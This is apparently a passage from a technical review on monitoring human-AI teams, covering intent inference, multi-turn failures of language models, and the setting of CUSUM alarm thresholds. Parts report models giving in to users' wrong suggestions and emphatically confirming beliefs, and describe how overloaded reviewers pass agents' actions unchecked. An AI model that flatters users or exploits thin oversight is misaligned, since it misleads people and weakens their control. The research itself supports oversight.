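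Much of the gain probably came from the better view, because hiding the partner is what makes both games difficult. Two more groups would have helped settle this, one that could see the robot's position on the screen throughout and one that received the best plan at fixed times, whatever anyone intended. If the group that could see the robot had also scored about 90, a shared map would be a simpler solution than an AI coach.

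The coach can still be useful, because a control room often has more information than any one crew member, and crews rarely have time to study everything it could send them. An estimate of what the crew members intend helps the coach choose which information to pass on.

### The ASIST programme

People who share an intent can still clash because they believe different things. If the analyst hasn't heard that the north road is closed, both members may want to find the vehicle quickly but head in opposite directions. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others theory of mind. The US military research agency DARPA funded work on giving software a version of this ability in a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST).

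*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 64 three-person teams that searched a collapsed building in *Minecraft*. Players could leave numbered markers outside rooms. Two players on each team were told that marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here", but the third was told the reverse. Nobody told the players that their instructions might differ. The players also had different incomplete maps.

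Six research groups each built an AI agent to predict the team's final score, work out which player had which map and which marker meanings, and predict whether a player would enter a room after seeing a misleading marker. Two or three human observers did the same tasks from video and audio. On 24 test missions, the observers did better on average than every agent on all four tasks. The agents nearly always beat guessing, but none was consistently the best, and they were furthest behind the observers on the questions about false beliefs.

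The agents worked from the game's event messages, without the video that the observers watched, so the comparison doesn't isolate skill at inferring what players were thinking. It is also unclear how much the players' behaviour revealed about their maps. The agents' guesses about the markers improved during a mission, but their guesses about the maps did not reliably improve. Other researchers in the programme found that players often ignored their maps, and when they did, their behaviour couldn't show which map they had.

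Other comparisons with human observers had different results. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, describe ToMCAT, an agent that estimates which player has the reversed markers. It tracks what each player has seen in the past few seconds and which marker they then place. It also estimates which marker meaning the team has adopted, because a player may abandon their own instructions to fit in with the others. On 52 missions, it picked the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions, it scored 41% and human observers scored 33%, a difference of about one mission. *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* covers a similar rescue task, in which the agents outperformed the observers overall.

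Human observers are therefore a poor standard for this kind of monitor, since they ranged from better than every agent to no better than guessing. It is better to check the monitor against the known answer, and by that measure ToMCAT was wrong in about a third of missions even in its larger test. Many of its errors had simple causes. Some players hardly used the markers, and one used marker 2 for rooms full of rubble. ToMCAT had no category for rubble, so it counted this as evidence of reversed instructions.

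Charles River Analytics, which built one of the six agents, later developed an AI coach that infers which goals and beliefs could have produced the behaviour it observes. Hyland, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *AI Inference of Team Effectiveness for Training and Operations* that the coach's inferences were 35% better than those of rule-based systems, and that its agreement with human coaches on interventions was 42–68% higher than with a simpler method of inference. These are the company's own figures, and agreement with human coaches is evidence of good interventions only if the coaches' own advice is good.

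### Modelling the team's condition instead of its plans

Another ASIST agent, described in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023), has no model of the task. It uses a POMDP, the framework for acting on a belief about a hidden state, which here consists of five qualities of the team, including coordination, motivation and how well members support each other. Other groups' software supplies the observations, such as estimates of effort, trust and anxiety. Joint tasks are more likely to progress when coordination is good, so the agent lowers its estimate of coordination when they stall. It then chooses the message it expects to improve these qualities most.

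Such an agent could in principle move from a rescue game to a drone crew without learning about drones, but its inferences would be vague. It could infer that the analyst and the pilot are poorly coordinated, but not that the analyst should switch to the south road.

In a trial with 13 teams, this agent's teams had the lowest mission scores in the programme's comparison and the highest score for collective effort. The low scores are weak evidence about the method, because these teams had generally started with weaker gaming skills than those with other advisers, and the agent intervened less often than any other. Pynadath and colleagues also set the model's links and weights by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

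### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Westby and Riedl, in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, compare beliefs directly. They used chat logs from 29 teams of five people who were solving a problem with five possible answers. In their simulation, each person has a software agent that estimates what that person believes and what each of the person's neighbours believes. From the messages its person has received, the agent forwards the one that would bring a neighbour's beliefs closest to its own person's, or none if none would help. The gap between two sets of beliefs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

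$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i Q(i)\ln\frac{Q(i)}{P(i)}$$

where *Q(i)* and *P(i)* are the probabilities that the two people assign to answer *i*. If one is 90% sure of the north road and the other 90% sure of the south road, the divergence is 1.76. If each is only 60% sure, it is 0.08.

*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* reports that forwarding these messages raised simulated performance by 4.9%, to 82.1%, significantly more than forwarding messages at random, but no real team received them. The measure also ignores whether a disagreement matters. For example, the analyst and the pilot could diverge by 1.76 over the name of a village without losing an image. Socratic's rule avoids this problem because it counts only differences that lower the expected return. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses divergence between partners' beliefs as a signal for intervening in work with language models.

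At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Yuening Zhang modelled beliefs at several levels: what the pilot plans, what the analyst thinks the pilot plans, and what the pilot thinks the analyst knows. Zhang used dynamic epistemic logic, which *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes as a formal way to reason about how knowledge and beliefs change over time. One can picture it as a set of possible situations and a record of which ones each team member still considers possible. Members who notice a message or an action can rule out some of those situations.

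Suppose command closes the north road and tells only the pilot, who assumes that the analyst heard too. The analyst goes north, and the pilot goes south without mentioning the closure. A monitor that tracks only intent can detect that they are taking different roads. If it also tracks what each person thinks the other believes, it can identify the missing message and predict that the pilot won't pass it on.

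*Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans* (Zhang, 2024) describes a coordinating system called TARS, which Zhang and four colleagues also presented at a 2024 robotics conference as *Risk-Bounded Online Team Interventions via Theory of Mind*. TARS assigns probabilities to the possible sets of beliefs and intervenes only when the team's risk of failure passes a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% and there is a 30% chance that the analyst missed the news. If the mission fails half the time in that case and 2% of the time otherwise, the total risk is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 16.4%, so TARS would intervene. If the analyst then opened a southern map section and the chance that they had missed the news fell to 10%, the risk would be 6.8% and TARS would not intervene.

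A limit on risk suits missions where one outcome must not happen, while Socratic's comparison of returns suits work in which small losses add up. TARS also has a wider choice of interventions. According to MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration*, it can correct a belief, tell someone what to do or ask a question. Asking a team member "Did you hear that the north road is closed?" is often better than guessing whether they know.

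The MIT account describes TARS as able to oversee teams of people and AI agents, but Zhang tested it in simulations, including one of a household. In one household task, a robot had to choose a container to match a person's drink, and the coordinator corrected the robot's misunderstanding of which drink the person wanted. Socratic (2025) notes that TARS had not been applied or evaluated with human team members, so its advantage over simpler methods in a real crew is unknown.

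### What intent inference requires

All these methods choose from a predefined list of possible intents or beliefs. Suppose the analyst is checking a camera fault, which isn't on the list, and opens map sections at random. One time in eight, the first three will all be northern, and the monitor will assign 90% probability to a plan the analyst doesn't have. Adding "something else" to the list barely helps after only three sections, because three northern sections fit "north" better than they fit random browsing. The MIT group hopes to use machine learning to generate new possibilities during a task, but TARS currently works from a fixed set.

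The labels also take a lot of work to collect. Socratic's training used labels equivalent to about 48 complete runs of each game, and participants could provide them because each intent was a place on a map that they could click. An analyst would find it harder to label an intent such as "checking whether the pilot has misunderstood me". Labelling can also alter behaviour. In Socratic's training games, participants could pick up a box only at the destination they had selected, which may have made them more single-minded than usual. Updating the AI pilot might also require new recordings, since people may change their plans differently when their partner behaves differently.

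More data doesn't remove every ambiguity. Seo and colleagues point out that someone carrying a box is almost certainly going to the truck, while someone with empty hands could be heading for any box. Intent is therefore hardest to infer before people commit to a goal, which is also when a correction would save the most time. Asking them directly may be the best option at that stage.

Finally, Socratic and TIC assume that the monitor has access to the full state of the task. ToMCAT assumes that players notice every victim on their screens, and its creators attribute some of its errors to this assumption. TARS allows for actions that team members don't see, but this takes more computation, which the MIT group still wants to reduce. Over a real road in fog, it may be unclear exactly where the drone is or what the analyst can make out in the picture. The monitor then has to estimate the situation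 and the intent together, and a wrong estimate of one can make the other look certain. For example, if the monitor places the drone over the wrong road, an analyst who is following the drone will appear to be ignoring it.

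## Tracking long exchanges with language models and AI agents

Intent inference needs a list of possible plans, but there is rarely one for a conversation with a language model (software that produces text in response to text). Suppose the analyst uses such a model to help write the end-of-shift report. Over thirty messages, the analyst asks for a table of sightings, adds that times should be local, suggests leaving out parked vehicles but decides to keep them, and then asks whether the traffic looks like a supply run. Nobody could list in advance all the requests and changes that might come up in this conversation.

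Either side can also drift. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary without new data, points out that an update or a new memory can change how the "same" assistant behaves between sessions. It also questions the assumption that teammates who keep updating each other move closer together, because with an open-ended partner each update may take them further apart.

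A monitor needs no extra sensors to follow these exchanges, because every instruction, reply and correction is already recorded as text. But a reply's wording is a poor guide to its reliability. Moghaddam and Alipour report that deployed models rarely express doubt unprompted and tend to sound too sure when asked how confident they are.

| What degrades | How to measure it | What an ordinary log lacks |
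|---|---|---|
| The model loses or misreads instructions | Accuracy on the same task given in one message and over several | The one-message version |
| The person hands over judgement | Ratings of how far the person defers | What the person would have concluded alone |
| Each side's errors strengthen the other's | Both sides' errors before and after the exchange | A "before" for either side |

### When the model loses the thread

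The standard test comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They cut 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one original problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time.

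In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, covering 15 models and six kinds of task, models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting itself lost little information. The test was lenient in that a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was right, so the models often had several tries.

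Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, but unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. One successful conversation is therefore weak evidence that the same request will succeed again. The models tended to answer too early, guess missing details and then build on those guesses.

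*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models with users who revealed details gradually, revised them or switched to a related task. On school maths problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% when it received everything at once. It scored 96.0% after two gradual revelations, 97.0% after two revisions, 87.5% after two switches and 80.5% after two of each. The losses varied by task and model. In software engineering, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped only from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2's didn't drop.

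Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found much larger losses with eight models and 414 tasks:

| How the user gave the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| Over several turns | 55.4% |
| Over several turns, with two clarifications | 51.0% |
| Over several turns, with a proposed change that the user then accepted | 49.9% |
| Over several turns, with a proposed change that the user then rejected | 47.4% |

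The last row matches the analyst who considers leaving out parked vehicles and decides against it. Across ten models, 59.6% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content. The models apparently treated the user's mention of something as a request for it.

The drop from 91.7% to 55.4% needs to be read with some caution. On the 107 database tasks, five of the eight models got either 45 or 46 right over several turns, although they differ considerably in size and ability. This suggests that the conversations or the scoring impose a ceiling. Comparisons between the multi-turn conditions are safer, because any ceiling would affect all of them.

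Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, rather than a lack of capability. Tack and colleagues partly tested this by restating the complete, correct request at every turn. GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for the one-message version. Misunderstanding could therefore explain about ten of the fifteen lost points, but the other five were lost even when the model had the correct request.

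Some strong models keep using evidence from earlier in a conversation. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests this ability, GPT-5 had a retention score of 94.0%, compared with 73.9% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But a good score on single questions does not guarantee a good score over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the best method of retrieving documents for a model also had the largest absolute loss over several turns.

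A model can also damage the work when there is no earlier conversation to confuse it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields and pairs of edits in which the second reversed the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. Each edit ran in a new session, but after 20 edits Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. This is equivalent to losing about 1.4% per edit, although the actual errors were infrequent and severe. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models made almost no errors.

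### When the person hands over judgement

Unlike the Wharton puzzle experiments, ordinary conversations contain no planted errors, so researchers have to judge from the text whether the person is still deciding anything. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers such judgements for 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

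They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own, or actions that don't reflect their values. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On the scale for actions, the rating is "mild" if someone asks for input but still makes the decision, "moderate" if they regularly delegate significant decisions, and "severe" if they hand over many decisions in different areas of life.

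Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. Signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these as likely lower bounds, since few people return to a chat to report regret.

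Conversations that risked distorting beliefs mostly escalated, while those in which people delegated actions mostly stayed at the same level. A monitor that looks only for escalation would miss many people who hand over decisions at a steady rate. User satisfaction is also an unreliable warning sign, because people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations rated moderate or severe.

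The scale would need changes before it could be used on the analyst. It rates technical help as "none", so an analyst who let the assistant decide whether all 200 images showed a vehicle might also be rated "none". A version for work could instead track whether each request includes the analyst's own judgement, as "Check my conclusion that this is a supply run" does and "What should I conclude?" doesn't. The second request may still be sensible if the assistant is reliable, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring isn't harmful in itself. To find out whether deference reduces accuracy, the monitor would still need the analyst's first judgements.

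### When each side's errors feed the other's

A feedback loop needs influence in both directions. Let *h* be the analyst's bias, measured as the percentage points by which they over-report vehicles. Suppose the assistant responds to each exchange with a bias of *a* times the analyst's, and the analyst then moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the assistant. After one exchange,

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+w(a\,h_t-h_t)=h_t\,[1+w(a-1)]$$

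With *a* = 1.5 and *w* = 0.4, the bias grows by 20% per exchange, so 3 points become about 7.5 after five exchanges. If the assistant is less biased than the analyst, with *a* = 0.5, the same five exchanges reduce the bias to about 1 point. If the assistant has a fixed bias of 4.5 points whatever the analyst says, the analyst's bias moves towards 4.5 and settles there. This is ordinary influence, and correcting the assistant would be enough to fix it.

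There is evidence for both halves of the loop, in which users sway assistants and assistants sway users. In the medical dialogues of *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), larger models could stick to a correct answer but struggled to keep declining to choose when the user repeatedly suggested wrong answers. An assistant that starts with "the image is too foggy to tell" might therefore give in to an analyst who keeps insisting there is a vehicle. For the second half, Sharma and colleagues describe users who sought confirmation of a belief, received it in emphatic language and then built further claims on it. Their data are observational, so they can't show how far the user or the assistant would have drifted without the other's influence.

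*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments on the whole loop whose results point in opposite directions. In work by Glickman and Sharot (2025), human-AI interaction amplified initially small biases in judgement. In a story-revision experiment, however, groups made up only of AI systems lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. Preliminary results on the spread of opinions also showed less polarisation in mixed networks. These results suggest that *a* in the formula can be above or below 1, depending on who is in the group and what they are doing.

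A monitor can easily check the model's half of the loop by giving the same facts to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation and comparing the answers over several runs. If the fresh copy's answer is usually "too foggy to tell" while the analyst's assistant's is "vehicle", the conversation has probably shifted the answer. This check can't be run on the analyst, so for that half the monitor again depends on first judgements.

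### What approvals, interruptions and corrections reveal

In this section, an AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching and editing files. Suppose the unit has an agent compile the reports and asks the analyst to approve its actions. If 40 requests arrive each hour and a proper check takes three minutes, an analyst with nothing else to do can check only 20 of them properly. The analyst would have to approve the other 20 without a proper check or leave them waiting.

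The monitor can detect incomplete checking from timestamps alone. If an analyst approved 40 requests in an hour, they had time to fully check at most 20, however careful they were. If 2 of the 40 actions are harmful and the analyst checks a random 20, there is a 24% chance that both get through. The analyst may not manage even 20 checks, because their own images already fill the hour.

Requiring approval for every step can quickly produce that many requests. When Laban and colleagues tested models that could use tools to edit documents, the models made 8 to 12 tool calls per task on average. An agent that needed approval for every call would reach 40 requests in three to five tasks. Each edit might also look harmless while the document gradually became corrupted. Comparing the current document with the original would detect this better than approving edits one at a time.

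Approval rates and review times are ambiguous signs of attention. Interruptions are stronger evidence, because someone who stops an agent partway through a task has usually noticed something. But fewer interruptions could mean that the agent has improved or that nobody is watching. Someone who stops approving individual steps but interrupts more often may have changed how they supervise without paying less attention.

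Corrections are the most informative because they describe the problem. If the analyst has to ask for local time twice, the agent has lost an instruction. If the analyst writes "Actually, let's do the south road instead", the task has changed, and Tack and colleagues found models weakest at this kind of change on the maths problems.

An agent's actions can reveal trouble before the person reacts. In the software tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.1 solved 72% of problems when it had the whole task at once and none when the user switched tasks, while GPT 5.5 fell only from 86% to 82%. GPT 5.1 often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn. An analysis of agents' calls found that fewer than 4 in 100 ran or changed code, and the rest were searches. A rising share of searches might therefore be a useful warning, but that share needs to be compared with the same agent's normal work.

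### A second language model as labeller

Few organisations can pay people to read every conversation, so a second language model often does the labelling. It receives label definitions, some examples and the conversation, then labels each turn. Suppose the analyst asks for local time and the assistant answers in UTC. That answer is a misunderstanding, and the analyst's reply, "No, I said local time", is a repair. If the analyst instead replied, "Fine, whatever you think", that would count as deference. Some misunderstandings become visible only when someone repairs them, so a model labelling a live conversation may have to revise a label one turn later.

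Laban and colleagues used this method in a 2025 study to sort replies into seven kinds, including clarifications, hedges and attempts at an answer. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that the labeller or another part of the simulation had made errors in fewer than 5% of them. Sharma and colleagues compared their labeller's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of the human rating.

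The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a labeller that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except severe cases. Severe cases are also so rare that even a small error rate could distort their reported frequency of 0.076%. If the labeller wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure.

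Simple agreement has a similar weakness. Suppose a person and a labeller each mark 50 of 1,000 turns as deference, but only 20 of these are the same turns. They agree on 940 turns, or 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.94-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx0.37$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The monitor should also report how often two people agree with each other, because a labeller can't reasonably be expected to meet a standard that people don't.

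Labellers can misread who is deferring to whom. Sharma and colleagues searched for people who treated the AI as their master, but their labeller also flagged people who made the AI call *them* master. Subtle damage to documents is even harder to detect. Laban and colleagues tried general-purpose measures of how far documents had changed, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and these accounted for at most 25% of the variation in their specialised scores.

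A labeller is also more likely to flag something in a longer conversation, because it checks more turns. If it wrongly flags 3% of turns, a 30-turn conversation has a 60% chance of at least one false flag. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked opening replies and whole conversations for problems such as flattery. All 15 models tested on both broke at least one rule in a larger share of the whole conversations, which the paper attributes partly to each check covering several replies. Rates per turn are therefore better for comparing short and long exchanges.

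A labeller may also favour models from its own family. *EUDAIMONIA* used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, which ranked itself 14th of 16 in whole conversations. This is mild evidence against favouritism, but the judge could still miss the same problems as the models it rates.

### Check-ins, summaries and restarts

A fixed check-in is a question, repeated at set intervals, about whether the exchange is still on course. A summary of shared understanding lists the current requirements for the person to confirm, and a restart moves those requirements to a new conversation. The language model tests provide evidence only about lost instructions, so the table's other two columns are inferences from how the degradation works.

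| | Lost instructions | Ceded judgement | Errors that feed each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check-in | Little repair, and possible harm | Helps if the person has to give their own view | Helps if it brings in outside evidence |
| Confirmed summary | Repairs part of the loss | Helps if the person writes or corrects it | Exposes disagreements, but can preserve a shared error |
| Restart | Repairs most of the loss | Little effect | Clears the model's side only |

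Check-ins can make the assistant less accurate. In four models tested by Chen and colleagues, four rounds of neutral clarification lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, and four rounds of proposing and rejecting changes lowered it by 20.8. Asking the analyst in a separate window would be safer because it would keep the question and answer out of the text the assistant works from. A check-in that makes the analyst stop and answer before continuing is also one of the interventions that deliberately slow people down.

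The evidence for summaries is stronger. In the 2025 tests, restating every requirement in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6, while repeating the requirements at every turn raised it only to 65.3. GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete original instruction. A final summary is hard to time in a real conversation because nobody knows which message will be the last.

A summary should contain only what is still in effect. Even when Chen and colleagues put everything in a single message, mentioning a change and then rejecting it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. "Include parked vehicles" is therefore better than "We decided not to leave out parked vehicles", which mentions the rejected option and could cause the error it was meant to prevent. The analyst also has to check the summary, because a model that has misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in its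 summary.

A restart with a confirmed list resembles the single-list condition in which models kept 95.1% of their performance in 2025. It removes old guesses and rejected options from the model's input, but also any useful context that isn't on the list. An analyst who has become convinced of a supply run will probably still slant the evidence when describing it to the new assistant. A restart also doesn't repair a damaged report. In the document tests, every edit began in a new session and the damage remained, so the unit would also have to restore an earlier version of the report.

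## Setting alarms: thresholds, delays and false alarms

A monitor's estimate of how well a team is doing fluctuates even when nothing is wrong. An alarm rule determines which changes justify interrupting someone. A false alarm is one raised when nothing has degraded, and detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a degradation and the alarm. A less sensitive rule gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real degradation.

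### Four kinds of alarm rule

If the analyst gives a first judgement on every image, the monitor can, without waiting for the correct answers, count how often the analyst and the aid disagree. They disagree on 26% of clear images and 44% of foggy ones.

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as an alarm after any hour with at least 11 disagreements in 25 images. This alarm would go off in about 4% of clear hours and 58% of foggy ones. Anyone can check such a rule against the log, but the limit is the same for every analyst. A newer analyst who is right only 69% of the time when working alone disagrees with the aid on 35% of clear images and would set off the alarm in 23% of clear hours.

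A limit based on the person's own record avoids this problem. Two standard deviations above the usual hourly count is again 11 for our analyst but 14 for the newer one, who would reach it in only about 3% of clear hours. The differences between people can be large. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Even after five years, some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged and others accepted nearly all. However, if an analyst has always copied the aid, a limit based on their own record will treat the habit as normal and never catch it.

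Hourly limits also waste information, because two hours in a row with ten disagreements each would set off neither alarm. Cumulative sum (CUSUM) change detection keeps a running total, so weak evidence can add up, but someone has to specify in advance what normal and degraded behaviour look like.

A trained classifier learns the difference from labelled examples and can combine signals that are ambiguous alone, such as speed, switches to the aid's answer and image contrast. But a unit that sees fog twice a month has few training examples, and operators will find the classifier's alarms harder to check. Moghaddam and Alipour found a similar split in how systems choose interventions. They counted nine works with learned policies and six with rules or thresholds, and described rules as easy to inspect but brittle when conditions shift.

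A classifier can also supply the numbers that CUSUM adds up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) does this to detect when a language model starts making things up. Adding up a trained detector's scores cut the delay by 3.4 ± 0.7 tokens (word fragments). Giving the detector more of the preceding text cut it by 0.9 ± 1.6 tokens, which could easily be chance. The researchers set every detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate before comparing delays, because otherwise the detector that raised alarms most readily would look best.

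### CUSUM on the analyst's disagreements

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, trace CUSUM to a 1954 paper on quality control. After each image, the monitor updates the sum

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t),\qquad z_t=\ln\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{fog})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{clear})}$$

Each disagreement adds ln(0.44/0.26) = 0.526 to the sum, and each agreement adds ln(0.56/0.74) = −0.279. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. With *h* = 3, six disagreements in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

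In clear weather, the average step is 0.26 × 0.526 − 0.74 × 0.279 = −0.0695, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. In fog, the average step is +0.0754, so the sum tends to climb. Without the floor at zero, a hundred clear images would take the sum to about −7, and it would then need about 92 foggy images to climb back to zero.

We can calculate the average wait for an alarm by splitting the sum's path into cycles. Each cycle starts at a tiny value *ε* and ends when the sum either reaches *h*, which triggers an alarm, or falls to zero, which starts the next cycle. If a cycle ends in an alarm with probability *p*, the average wait is the average length of a cycle divided by *p*.

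In clear weather, the average value of *e* raised to the power of the sum does not change during an attempt, because 0.26 × (0.44/0.26) + 0.74 × (0.56/0.74) = 1. If we ignore overshoot, meaning that we treat the sum as landing exactly on *h* or zero, then

$$e^{\varepsilon}=p\,e^{h}+(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{p}\approx e^{h}-1$$

Wald's identity, the other ingredient in Wang and Xie's analysis, states that the average total change equals the average step times the average number of steps. An attempt changes the sum by *ph* − *ε* on average, so it lasts (*ε* − *ph*)/0.0695 images. Dividing by *p* gives

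$$\text{images between false alarms}\approx\frac{\varepsilon/p-h}{0.0695}=\frac{e^{h}-h-1}{0.0695}$$

The same argument works for fog with the signs reversed. There *ε*/*p* is about 1 − *e*⁻ʰ and the average step is +0.0754, so

$$\text{delay in images}\approx\frac{h-1+e^{-h}}{0.0754}$$

| Threshold | Images between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm in a clear 200-image shift | Delay after fog arrives |
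|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 230 | 58% | 27 images (65 minutes) |
| 4 | about 710 | 24% | 40 images (96 minutes) |
| 5 | about 2,050 | 9% | 53 images (just over 2 hours) |

The third column relies on *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, which shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. "Every 230 images" is therefore an average, and two false alarms can easily come in one morning.

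Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms nine times rarer but roughly doubles the delay, from 27 images to 53. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often fog comes. An analyst who always follows the aid gets 0.2 fewer correct answers per foggy image than when working alone, which adds up to 5.4 over the shorter delay and 10.6 over the longer one. If each false alarm makes the same analyst work alone for one clear hour, the analyst gets 2.5 fewer correct answers per false alarm.

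| Correct answers lost over 20 shifts | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog for half of one shift | 48 | 15 |
| Fog for half of every shift | 130 | 215 |

The higher threshold is better when fog is rare, because most of the loss at the lower threshold comes from its 17 false alarms. Raising the alarm quickly matters more when fog comes every day.

These figures are approximate. The sum usually jumps slightly past its threshold, which makes both waits somewhat longer, and the delay assumes the worst case, in which the sum is at zero when the fog arrives. More seriously, the formulas treat the images as independent. If several images in a row show the same awkward junction, disagreements will cluster and false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows. Other inputs, such as the entropy of a crew's communication, have the same problem because readings from overlapping windows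 share most of their data.

CUSUM is optimal in theory if both disagreement rates are known exactly, but here its advantage is modest. The hourly limit of 11 gives a false alarm about every 640 images and a delay of roughly 43 to 46 images, compared with about 39 for CUSUM when false alarms are equally frequent. CUSUM is also less sensitive when the change is smaller than expected. Its average step is positive only if disagreement exceeds 35%, so thin fog that raised disagreement to 33% could go undetected for a long time. A second sum set for a smaller change would help. A third could detect a fall in disagreement, which might mean that the analyst has started looking at the aid's answer first.

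If the monitor collects first judgements on only one image in five, a delay of 27 judgements becomes a delay of 135 images, which is longer than the 100 images of fog in our example.

Thresholds don't transfer well from one group to another. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for unequal performance across groups of patients, tried three thresholds in 48 runs. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold. A unit should instead decide in advance how many false alarms it can accept, set the threshold on its own data from normal operation, and repeat this when the population changes.

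Published delays also need careful reading, since researchers often average them only over the changes a detector caught. A strict threshold can then look fast because the average excludes the changes it missed. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which looks for changes in groups of learning software agents, one test led to a detection in just one of three runs.

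### Why most alarms can be wrong

When degradation is rare, most of the alarms from a detector that looks accurate can still be false. If 20 of 1,000 hours of work are degraded, a detector that catches 90% of degraded hours finds 18. If it also flags 5% of the 980 sound hours, it raises 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 hours were degraded, 82% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

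Catching more degraded hours barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector caught all 20, only 29% of its alarms would be correct, but if it caught 18 and flagged 1% of sound hours instead of 5%, 65% would be. Another solution is to follow each alarm with a second check. If that check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, 87% of the alarms it confirms will be correct. Running the same count again on the same images wouldn't achieve this, because it would repeat the same mistakes.

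### When people stop responding

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is under-reliance on the monitor itself. According to a rule of thumb in *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms*, people's response rate roughly matches how reliable they believe the alarms are, so they respond to about 10% of alarms from a system they think is 10% reliable.

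If the analyst responded to 27% of alarms, a monitor that detects 90% of degraded hours would lead to a response in only 24% of them. A less sensitive monitor could lead to a response in more of them. Suppose a higher threshold detects 70% of degraded hours and flags 1% of sound ones, so that 59% of its alarms are right. If the analyst again responded to alarms as often as they are right, they would respond in 41% of degraded hours.

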